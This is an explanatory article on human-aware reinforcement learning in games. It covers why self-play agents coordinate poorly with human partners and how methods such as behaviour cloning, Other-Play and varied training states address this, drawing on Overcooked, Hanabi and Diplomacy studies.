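# Human-aware reinforcement learning in games: agents that learn from and adapt to human players

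## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to be human-aware?

Human-aware reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that trains agents to play with or against people, and uses how people actually play to shape the training or the agent's choices during a match. An agent here is a program that controls a player in a game. "Aware" means that the designers took human behaviour into account, not that the agent is conscious. The research covers board, card and video games, and much of it concerns cooperation, where a program that plays very well with a copy of itself can be a bad teammate for a person.

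### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step of a game the agent receives the state, a description of the situation such as the position of every piece, and picks an action. The game moves to a new state and gives back a reward, a number that is higher when things go better. The rewards of one run of the game, called an episode, add up to the return:

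G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The agent's policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy, usually by changing the weights of a neural network, to increase the expected return. Nobody tells the agent which move was right, and a reward may arrive long after the move that led to it.

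When a game has a second player, the next state depends on what both players do. The usual formal description is the multi-agent Markov decision process, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, write as a tuple ⟨S, α, {Aᵢ}, T, R⟩. S is the set of states, α is the set of agents, and Aᵢ is the set of actions available to agent i. The transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and every agent's action. R assigns a reward to each state. "Markov" means that predicting the next state requires no history beyond the current state. Because all agents share R, this definition describes a common-payoff game, in which the players succeed or fail together. A competitive game such as chess would need a separate reward for each side.

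The easiest way to supply the second player during training is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing copies of itself, often including past versions, so its partner or opponent improves along with it. Training of this general kind produced the programs that did so well against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. Pure self-play involves no humans.

### Copying people and responding to them

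Behaviour cloning brings people in by way of recordings. Researchers record human games, cut each recording into pairs of a situation and the action the person took in it, and train a network to predict the action from the situation. This is ordinary classification. The network that Carroll and colleagues use takes an encoding of the state and puts out a probability for every possible action, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

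L = −(1/N) Σ log h(aₜ | sₜ)

Here h is the cloned policy, N the number of recorded pairs, and aₜ the action the person took in state sₜ. A pair adds about 0.11 to the sum if the clone gave that action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the loss, which is lowest when the clone's probabilities match how often people chose each action. The formula doesn't include the game's reward, so favoring a brilliant move that people did not make doesn't lower the loss.

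A clone can play the game itself. It can also serve as a human model, a stand-in for a person while another agent trains. That other agent then looks for the best response to it:

BR(h) = argmax_π E[ G | π, h ]

The goal is to find the policy π with the highest expected return when the partner (or opponent) plays h. If h stays fixed, the other player's choices can be treated as part of the environment's randomness, so the two-player problem becomes single-agent reinforcement learning. If there is a population of partners, the expected return is also averaged over them.

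The same idea works one move at a time. *Multiagent Learning II*, a set of lecture slides, gives it in a form that for two players comes to

EV(s, a) = Σ h(b | s) · Q(s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the partner's possible actions b, and Q is the value of the two actions taken together. Suppose two cooks meet head-on in a narrow corridor. They pass if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise they bump into each other. Let passing be worth 1 and bumping 0. If the human model keeps right 80% of the time, keeping right is worth 0.8 and keeping left 0.2, so the best response is to keep right. Neither side is better in itself, which is what makes the choice a convention. And the answer is only as good as the model: if the actual person always keeps left, an agent that best-responds to this model will walk into her every time.

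### The Overcooked kitchen

Much of the research uses a game with corridors like that one. Overcooked is a 2016 commercial video game in which players cook and serve dishes together. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version because existing environments had not been designed to make coordination hard.

Two cooks move on a grid. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, put the soup on a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served gives both players a reward of 20, and the aim is to serve as many as possible before time runs out. Each cook has six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the cook is facing (for example, a cook holding an onion and facing a counter puts the onion down). Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. The players can't send each other messages, so each has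 to infer the other's plan from their movements.

The original experiments scored episodes of 400 timesteps. Each soup occupies its pot for at least 20 timesteps, so a single pot yields fewer than 20 soups per episode, worth under 400 points. There are five standard kitchen layouts, and the layout determines what kind of coordination the score depends on.

| Layout | What the kitchen is like | What it tests |
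|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | A small shared space where the cooks easily collide | Moment-to-moment movement around a partner |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is better placed to load the pots, the other to deliver soup | Whether each player picks the job that suits its position |
| Coordination Ring | Cooks must travel between the bottom left and top right corners | Agreeing on routes and on who gives way |
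| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a dish alone; collisions are no longer a problem | Working out a joint strategy |
| Counter Circuit | Cooks can carry onions the long way round or pass them over a counter | Finding a shortcut that needs both players |

The software is still available as *Overcooked-AI* from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and now allows soups with up to three ingredients. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) calls the kitchen a popular benchmark for human-AI cooperation. Other groups have made their own variants. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), by Strouse, McKee and colleagues, the cooks make tomato soup, again in five kitchens. Much of what the field has learned about human partners therefore comes from a few small kitchens, and in the 2019 work each agent trained for only one. *The Overcooked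 Generalisation Challenge* (2024) responds to this with a benchmark that puts agents in unfamiliar kitchens with unknown partners.

### Winning, resembling a person, and being good to play with

People may want more from a game-playing agent than a high score. *Artificial Intelligence and Games* (Yannakakis and Togelius, 2025) separates playing to win from playing for experience, and under experience it lists human-like, fun, believable and predictable, followed by a question mark. The question mark seems right to me, because a hasty reader might otherwise take the four terms for synonyms. An agent can resemble a person and still be dull or maddening to play with, so resemblance and being good to play with need separate treatment.

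A chess engine that beats everyone fully meets the first aim. Yannakakis and Togelius give Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as one example of playing to win, and today's engines are far stronger. But a beginner who plays one loses every game, often without seeing why. Epstein argues in *Playing for More than the Win* that the drive for skill in AI can overlook significant aspects of intelligence, along with functions that matter to society.

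If a clone is trained on the chess games of beginners who often leave the queen undefended, the cross-entropy loss pushes it to do so just as often. It also loses like them, since imitation typically cannot exceed the demonstrator, as Carroll and colleagues note. Whether the clone is good to play with depends on who is playing. Another beginner might enjoy an even match, while a teammate of a similar clone in a cooperative game would have to cope with the clone's mistakes as well as their own.

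The remaining case is a plainly mechanical bot, such as one in the kitchen that only carries onions, always from the same dispenser to the same pot by the same path. It would not pass for a person or score especially well, but a partner could understand it within a minute and plan around it.

There is less evidence for this case than intuition suggests. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents in a game where a student and an agent herd virtual cows into a circle. One agent followed fixed rules, one was trained in self-play, and one was trained alongside the rule-follower. The paper argues that fixed rules make an agent's decisions predictable and so help a partner to coordinate. However, the study, which had 62 students, measured how far the choices and paths of agents and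 students overlapped with those of pairs of people. The rule-follower was the most human-like of the agents. Its rules came from observing human herders, so a mechanical design had produced human-like behaviour. The students' own paths did not differ significantly between agents. The paper describes "human-compatible behavior" on this basis, but overlap scores measure resemblance and cannot establish compatibility alone.

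Whether an agent is good to play with has to be measured separately from how well the team scores, and the simplest way is to ask the people who played with it. Strouse and colleagues had participants play with a series of agents and state, after every two episodes, which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They also recorded the team's score. In a common-payoff game, preference and score are likely to be related, since a partner who keeps getting in the way lowers the score and annoys the person. But a high score doesn't guarantee that people will like the agent, since one that did all the cooking itself might score well and leave the person with nothing to do.

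### From robot planning to reinforcement learning

The term "human-aware" comes from robotics, where it covered people's comfort and good manners toward them from the start. In *Toward Human-Aware Robot Task Planning*, Alami, Clodic, Montreuil and colleagues (2006) used it for planners, programs that work out a robot's sequence of actions in advance. Their planners were to account explicitly for people's abilities, needs and preferences, and for the constraints that a human presence imposes. The same laboratory's Human Aware Task Planner, which Montreuil, Clodic and Alami describe in *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, was meant to produce "socially acceptable" plans. In *A Human-Aware Robot Task Planner*, Cirillo, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2009) proposed that a household robot should consider the actions of a person sharing its space, partly to spare that person unwanted situations.

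Carroll and colleagues cite the 2006 paper and call a planner "human-aware" if it has a model of its partner. They released the code for their learning agents as HumanCompatibleAI's *Human-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, which is now a module of the Overcooked project. The standalone version remains only for reproducing the 2019 results. Their use of the term is narrower than the earlier one, because their agent considered a prediction of its partner's next action but not the partner's needs or preferences, and they measured success by the score.

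Two years later, Strouse and colleagues put "human-aware" in quotation marks and applied it to agents trained with a cloned human model. Their own agent trains without human data, so it falls outside the term in this narrow sense, although they built it for human partners and asked those partners what they thought of it. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "human-aware RL" as the name of a field. Its agents learn from recordings of people how to steer a partner towards better play. The link to robotics also remains, as *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) cites the 2006 paper.

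In the wide sense, an agent is human-aware if its design takes account of how people play or what they want. This sense is more useful because it allows agents that learn from human data to be compared with agents that don't. In either sense, the term describes what goes into an agent, not whether people are better off playing with it. Whether people are better off is closer to what Stuart Russell, the founder of the Berkeley center, means by human-compatible AI.

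### Why researchers use games

A game records every state and action during play. Carroll and colleagues used a web page to collect about 16 games between people for each layout, some 18,000 timesteps, which was enough to train a usable clone for most of the layouts. Simulated play is even easier to collect. In the herding study, each learning agent trained for 150 million steps, in 20 copies of the game running at 40 times normal speed. Human data from games is easier to collect than, say, recordings of people working beside robots, but Strouse and colleagues still call collecting it "onerous and expensive".

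Games also have scores, which give research groups a shared measure of success for comparing agents, and mistakes in a game harm nobody. Players are easy to find. The 2019 study recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and the 2021 study recruited 114 on Prolific, both online marketplaces for paid tasks, while bin Kamruddin and colleagues gave students course credit. These volunteers played for a short session in return for money or credit, so they are a different population from people who choose a game for pleasure and play it for months.

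## Why do agents that learn by playing themselves fail with human partners?

An agent that learns by self-play has experienced only its own way of playing. This does surprisingly little harm against a human opponent at chess or Go, but it can ruin a game with a human teammate. The definition of an equilibrium explains much of this difference, even without considering human psychology.

### Why self-play is safe in two-player zero-sum games

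In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let V(π₁, π₂) be the first player's expected return when the two follow policies π₁ and π₂. The second player's expected return is then −V(π₁, π₂). A pair of policies (π₁*, π₂*) is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. The second player therefore cannot make −V any larger by switching to another policy π₂, which is the same as saying

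V(π₁*, π₂) ≥ V(π₁*, π₂*) for every π₂

An agent that plays π₁* therefore gets at least the equilibrium value on average against any opponent. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent's expected return stays the same or rises, even if the agent has no model of people.

Self-play finds such an equilibrium if it converges, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) note in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In practice, training only approximates an equilibrium, and the gap can be wide. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA, without human data, on a two-player version of Diplomacy, a board game of conquest in which everyone moves at once. A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal actions in a turn. DORA therefore uses a neural network to propose a short list of actions, computes an approximate equilibrium among them, and trains on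 the result.

In 26 games against top players of this version, DORA's average score was 78% after a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of chance. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. But a second agent, which the researchers trained solely to beat a frozen copy of DORA, won 90.5% of the time. The guarantee applies only to exact equilibria, and DORA had large weaknesses. The human experts evidently didn't find enough of them to win.

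### What changes when the payoff is shared

In a common-payoff game the second player's return is V as well, so the same equilibrium condition now reads

V(π₁*, π₂) ≤ V(π₁*, π₂*) for every π₂

The equilibrium value is now an upper bound on the score rather than a lower bound. If the partner departs from π₂*, the team's score stays the same or drops, and the equilibrium condition doesn't limit how far it drops.

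Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees, in which the agent picks left or right and then the person does. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the most damaging reply, so it goes right, where it expects a payoff of 3. The person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent goes left because that branch contains the best outcome, worth 8 to both players if the person then goes right. The person goes left instead, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

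In the second tree, the agent wrongly treated the good reply as certain. If the person finds it with probability p, going left is worth 8p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 7p. At p = 0.5 that is 4.5, and a safer branch might well be better. Self-play in effect sets p to 1, because a well-trained copy always finds the good reply. Robotics researchers already knew this. One reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues objected that the benefit of modelling people, instead of assuming that they play optimally, was well studied in human-robot interaction. The paper added a test with deep reinforcement learning, in which self-play agents scored far worse with a simulated person than with their own copies.

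### Ten levers

Two players who make no mistakes can still fail together, so human error is only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues show this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If both choose the same lever, the reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing.

A self-play agent makes both choices during training, so it soon settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1.0 every time. A second agent, trained separately, also settles on one of the nine, but nothing leads it to choose the same one. The two match one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both had chosen the tenth lever, they would have earned 0.9. Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random seeds and found that self-play agents reached 1.0 in training but failed when paired with each other.

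More training would not have helped, because an agent paired with a copy of itself loses 0.1 by choosing the tenth lever. The better self-play optimizes, the more reliably the agent avoids the one choice that two strangers could agree on.

### Other-Play

The nine levers are interchangeable: swap any two and the game is the same. Hu and colleagues call such a relabelling a symmetry. In general it is a one-to-one relabelling φ of the states, actions and observations that leaves the game's rules and rewards unchanged. Φ is the set of all of them. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂), where J is the team's expected return. Their method, Other-Play, maximizes instead

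J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

with every φ in Φ equally likely. The agent still trains with itself, but its partner's choices pass through a random relabelling first.

This turns out to be the right objective for two agents that trained apart. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so J(π₁, φ₂(π₂)) equals J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁φ₂(π₂)) for any φ₁. If φ₁ and φ₂ are random and independent, the combination φ₁φ₂ is again a uniformly random symmetry, independent of φ₁. The Other-Play return is therefore

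J_OP(π) = E_φ₁,φ₂ [ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) ]

which is what a team earns when each player has picked its labels alone.

For the levers, let q be the total probability that each player puts on the nine better ones. Two players who both choose among the nine match one time in nine after relabelling, so

J_OP = q²/9 + 0.9(1 − q)²

This is 0.11 at q = 1, 0.9 at q = 0, and below 0.9 for every q in between, so Other-Play chooses the tenth lever. Hu and colleagues also prove that if all designers used Other-Play, none could gain by switching to another learning rule, and that no other stable arrangement of this kind gives a higher reward.

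The proof assumes that the designer can supply the symmetries, but *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that finding them is computationally hard. It uses k-level reasoning instead, in which agents at each level learn to respond to the level below. The 2020 paper had tried this without success, and the 2022 paper got competitive results by training all levels at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) expands the set of symmetries with learned transformations that go beyond relabelling. Applying 11 of these to Other-Play agents in the card game Hanabi hardly changed the average score (23.34 against 23.59 out of 25).

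Other-Play also assumes that the players share no labels, which is a more serious problem with human partners because people do share them. If the levers stood in a row, many people might choose the first one, and a person asked to meet a friend somewhere in New York can make a sensible guess about where to go. Hu and colleagues discuss such "focal points" but set them aside. Other-Play further assumes a partner designed to play with strangers, and no proof covers an ordinary human player.

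### What a colour hint means in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The maximum score is 25, and three wrong plays end the game. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints, which are limited and may only point out a colour or a rank.

Because hints are scarce, self-play agents learn to give them extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of "blue" as a signal to play the first card from the left. Such a code works very well if the partner knows it. Hu and colleagues paired an agent that had learned to use a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card" with one that took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

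Permuting the colours in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged, which gives it 5! = 120 symmetries (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). To use Other-Play, Hu and colleagues gave each copy of the agent its own random colour permutation in every training game, so a private code for blue would not work. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and network design, and paired agents within each method. The base method was a leading self-play algorithm of the time. The auxiliary task trained an agent to predict whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown.

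| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods score almost the same with their training partners, so those scores alone give no reason to prefer one. Other-Play sacrifices almost none of its score here, whereas in the lever game it gave up a tenth of the payoff. It also failed to remove some private codes. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colours are permuted and is no easier for a stranger to guess.

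Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent, without being told anything about either. The researchers used the same decks for both agents and alternated the order. People averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. Other-Play won 15 of the 20 comparisons on matching decks, tied 2 and lost 3.

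The self-play agent in this human test, a different agent from those that scored 2.52, averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, but scored only 9.15 with people. Good cross-play between such similar agents is therefore weak evidence that an agent will play well with people. Even the Other-Play agent scored about eight points lower when its partner was a person. It did about as well as an earlier hand-coded agent, designed for people, that had averaged around 15.0 in a separate study.

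Researchers now test language models in similar ways. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses Hanabi and a miniature version of it, with payoffs made symmetric so that the players face a coordination problem.

### Seven-player Diplomacy

The full game of Diplomacy is still zero-sum, but it has seven players, so the proof above no longer applies. The proof assumed that the agent gains whatever its opponent loses, but with seven players, a third player may gain instead. Players also have to ally temporarily to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must coordinate through their orders alone. A unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly, and there may be several equally good ways to match them.

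Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA from scratch for this game too and tested one copy against six copies of another agent. An agent as strong as its opponents would score 1/7, or 14.3%. DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a strong earlier agent built on human games. Against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent also trained on human games, DORA scored 22.8%, while SearchBot scored 49.4%.

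A single SearchBot also did badly among six DORAs, scoring only 1.1%. The researchers conclude that DORA plays well, but within an equilibrium very different from the human one. I find their comparison of two DORAs trained from different random seeds most persuasive. Each did badly among six copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%, so this failure, like the one in the much smaller lever game, doesn't depend on anything peculiar to human play.

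The starting point of training made a large difference. An agent that began from networks trained on human games, and kept drawing its candidate actions from the human-trained one, scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs. These seven-player tests included no people, so they give only indirect evidence of how DORA would fare with them; they show how it fares among agents shaped by human data. A later paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), kept DORA as a from-scratch comparison and started its other agents from behaviour cloning.

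### Did mixed teams in Capture the Flag and Dota 2 prove otherwise?

Two well-known systems seem to contradict this, because teams that combined them with people did well. Carroll and colleagues reply that the teams may have done well because of the agents' individual ability rather than coordination.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III. Forty people with experience of such games then played in randomly mixed teams, without communicating or knowing which players were agents. People beat a team of two agents only when their own teammate was an agent, and even then their chance of winning was 5%. Jaderberg and colleagues took this as a sign that agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates.

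But swapping a weaker player for a stronger one would help a team even if the two ignored each other. The agents hit with 80% of their tags, the game's version of shots, compared with 48% for people, and reacted to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559. Agents still won more often than people after the researchers cut their accuracy to a human level, so aim doesn't fully explain their advantage, but the rest could come from other individual skills, such as better navigation. The paper's rating system can't separate individual skill from teamwork either, because it treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' ratings, with no term for how well two particular players work together.

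One task in the paper comes closer: two players fetch flags without opponents. A pair of the final agents averaged 37 flags per match, compared with 9 for a self-play baseline. But each pair consisted of two copies of one agent, and replacing one copy with a person would have been more informative. The final agents also trained in a population of 30 with changing teammates, not through pure self-play, so their success with people would not show that self-play works with human partners.

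Dota 2, a battle game for two teams of five, is the better test of self-play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system in which copies of one network controlled all five heroes. It played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest. In a 2019 post, OpenAI reported that the system could nevertheless play with people in some of the five positions, with no extra training, and that this worked better than its developers had expected. Testers felt supported by the bots and had fun. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, 18,689 people tried the cooperative mode.

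That is evidence that a self-play agent can be a tolerable teammate. But OpenAI's post gives only impressions of mixed teams, not results. The bots had also beaten the world champions, and a teammate that strong can win fights and destroy buildings without much help. In Hanabi, players can't see their own cards, so a player who misreads the hints can't make up for it with skill. The reply from Carroll and colleagues is therefore plausible for both games but unproven. To test it, researchers would have to pair the same people with two agents of equal individual strength, only one of which was trained with partners unlike itself, and compare the teams' results.

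## How does training with a model of human play help?

An agent needs millions of timesteps of practice, and no group of volunteers could play for that long. In their Overcooked study, Carroll and colleagues therefore trained an agent to play with a clone, a model that imitates recorded human play, and then tested the agent with real people. Later researchers have reused both the recordings and the test procedure.

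### Two clones for each kitchen

For each layout, the researchers split the 16 or so recorded human-human games into two groups and trained a clone on each. One clone became the agent's training partner. The other, called the human proxy, stood in for a person in the tests. If one clone had served both purposes, an agent could have scored well just by learning that clone's peculiarities.

Sixteen games is little data for training a neural network, so the clones received 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, instead of a full description of the kitchen. They still sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three timesteps in the same place. Most clones performed about as well as an average person in three of the kitchens, but considerably worse in Forced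 Coordination and Counter Circuit.

Training an agent with the clone from the start usually failed. A competent clone earns points by itself, so the agent never learned to cook. The researchers therefore started with self-play and gradually increased the share of play with the clone until the agent trained only with the clone. In Cramped Room, the increase began after 500,000 timesteps and ended after 3 million. Forced Coordination needed no self-play phase, because neither cook can score there alone.

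### Results with the simulated person

With the proxy, the self-play agents struggled to match even the plain clone. Population-based training didn't solve the problem. In this method, several agents (three in this study) train with one another, and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both the self-play and population-trained agents, and the plain clone usually scored in between.

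A slow partner limits the score whatever the agent does, so some of the drop was not due to poor coordination. To find out how much, the researchers trained another agent directly with the proxy. This pair scored less than two self-play agents together, which gives an idea of how much the partner's limits lowered the score. But the pair scored far more than a self-play agent did with the same proxy, and the partner's slowness can't explain that difference. The clone-trained agent came closer than the self-play agent to this pair's score, but fell short because the clone it trained with was not identical to the proxy.

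### Results with people

Both clones came from the same pool of recordings, so the training clone probably resembled the proxy more than any new person. The study with 60 people was the harder test. Each person played all five kitchens with one of three agents: self-play, population-trained or clone-trained.

An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, gave F(2, 224) = 6.49. If the choice of agent made no difference, an F that large would occur by chance in about two studies out of a thousand. In pairwise tests, the clone-trained agent did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). It did better than both in three of the five layouts and about as well as the better of them in the other two. In some layouts, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

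The result is less firm than it looks from these figures. The researchers removed 41 games because the recording was broken or because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06), though the advantage over population-based training remained significant. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, one referee pointed out that the error bars overlapped in all but two layouts. Another worried about learning effects, since everyone played the kitchens in the same order. That order was the same for all agents, so it can't explain why one did better overall, but it does make the effect of a kitchen hard to separate from the effect of practice.

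### Pots, routes and people who adapt

The Asymmetric Advantages layout has two pots. The self-play agents used only the top one, while people used both, so an agent might stand waiting for the person to deliver soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The agent trained with a clone of human play had learned to use either pot, depending on the situation.

In Coordination Ring, the cooks travel around a loop. For each part of the task, self-play agents usually expected traffic in only one direction, a convention like the choice of lever in the lever game. People had no such preference, so agent and person kept colliding until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent could lead or follow. When it carried a plate to a finished soup, it took the shorter path even if a person was in the way, but when it carried onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route.

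The clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play agents was smaller with people than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people learn during a game. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents always delivered soup by the same path, even when a person was standing in it. People learned to stay out of the way, which the proxy could not do. Such learning would narrow the gap because it helps most with an agent that has odd habits. The clone-trained agent had also never practised with a partner that adapts.

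This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. Another possible explanation is that the two sets of results come from slightly different agents, because the researchers improved their training settings after the human study and reran only the simulations.

### When the human model is wrong

The same paper also tested planning, but in only two kitchens because it was slow. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, carried out its own first action, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. Two of these planners paired together outscored pairs of self-play agents. When the planner was paired with the proxy, its score fell sharply, largely because it planned for a partner that moves without hesitation. A planner that used the exact proxy as its partner model did well with the proxy, but one that used the training clone got stuck.

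To keep the search manageable, the researchers had made every player always choose its most probable action. Suppose the clone predicts that the proxy will step aside, but the proxy stays put. The planner waits and nothing in the kitchen changes, so the next timestep brings the same wrong prediction and the same two actions. Without randomness to break it, this loop often lasted for the rest of the game, and the pair earned little or nothing.

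Reinforcement learning has a less visible version of this problem. Training favours policies that score well with the clone, including some that do so only because the clone is wrong about how people play. For example, a safe plan might earn 100 points, while passing onions over a counter earns 150 if the partner picks them up and 20 if not. With a clone that picks them up 90% of the time, passing onions averages 137 points, so training favours it over the safe plan. If real people pick them up only 30% of the time, it averages 59 with them.

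Such errors are hard to avoid. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) explain in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that training gives the agent an incentive to exploit the clone's biases by moving into situations that differ from those in games between people. The clone has little or no data on these situations. As one remedy, Carroll and colleagues propose recording people playing with the current agent, retraining the clone on those games, and repeating the process.

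### Human data or just variety?

A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with one meets a wider range of situations. Perhaps that variety explains the benefit, and the clone's resemblance to a person made no difference. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it unlikely. They argued that population-based training should also make agents more robust and that planners can handle any state, yet both did badly with the proxy. The first argument is weak, because a population of three agents with the same network design offers little variety. The planners' results are better evidence, although the partner's speed caused much of their trouble.

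*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the variety explanation with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob can tell which animal she saw from whether the number is odd or even, so he could succeed with any Alice. But a Bob trained in self-play has seen only the bulbs that his own Alice lights, and he fails with a new Alice. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with every Alice, even though random pressing doesn't resemble human play.

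They then looked for the same effect in Overcooked. For each kitchen, they trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more with extra starting states. They collected these states by repeatedly pairing the second group of agents with one another during training and saving every tenth state. Later training games started from the saved states. Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself, so the agents could not develop shared conventions.

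| Layout | Ordinary self-play, with own copy | Ordinary self-play, in cross-play | Extra states, with own copy | Extra states, in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The extra states nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and doubled the cross-play score in Coordination Ring without human data. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with new partners in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar states, and that the original game is a poor test of coordination.

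All of these partners were agents, though, and an agent that plays well with other agents may play less well with people. Ordinary self-play agents work together almost perfectly in Cramped Room, yet it was one of the kitchens in which they did worse with people than the clone-trained agent did. People evidently create situations that self-play agents do not create for one another. When Gessler and colleagues played with the published 2019 agents, they found that if a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. The clone-trained agents had these problems too, so a handful of recordings had not covered the variety of human play either.

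An agent can become a good Overcooked partner without human data. Fictitious Co-Play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, outscored agents trained with a clone of human play when paired with human partners. Carroll and colleagues suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force self-play to find more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this on a vast number of kitchens in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, and report better scores with people than population-based training. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) likewise credits exposure to varied, suboptimal partners for its results with people.

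Human data could still be useful. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2019 paper, comments in the Alignment Newsletter that Fictitious Co-Play agents will not learn specific quirks of human play, which an agent trained on human data could, at least in theory, use to work more efficiently. In the discussion under *Human-AI Collaboration*, a post about the 2019 paper, one participant also argues that the more kinds of partner an agent has to cope with, the less well it can coordinate with them.

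### Starting from an agent that can already cook

The 2019 clones used hand-picked inputs and learned one kitchen at a time. Yang and colleagues wanted a single human model for about 10¹³ small kitchens. Hand-picking inputs for all of them would have been very difficult, so their network took the full game state as input.

Yang and colleagues reduced the data needed to clone human players by starting with the weights of an agent trained through self-play across the range of kitchens. A network with random weights chooses actions more or less at random, so starting from one amounts to assuming that people do too until the data corrects this. People are usually much closer to optimal. The self-play agent could already make soup, so the clone only had to learn from the recordings how people fall short of good play.

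In the test, a simulated person with settings partly fitted to human data played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens. Half of the data from these games was used for training. An ordinary clone delivered no soup in any of five test kitchens. The clone that started from the self-play agent did deliver soup, and its reward was much closer to the simulated person's, even though the two clones had almost the same cross-entropy loss.

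This happened because people mostly wait. The game runs so fast that they do nothing on about 55% of timesteps. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports a similar pace, with people typically taking three or four actions in the time the game allows for ten. Now take a clone that ignores the kitchen entirely and always gives waiting a probability of 0.55 and each of the other five actions 0.09. Its average loss is

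−(0.55 ln 0.55 + 0.45 ln 0.09) ≈ 1.41

compared with 1.79 for a uniformly random guess. A clone can thus lower its loss a good deal without learning anything about cooking, and a low loss is weak evidence that a human model can play.

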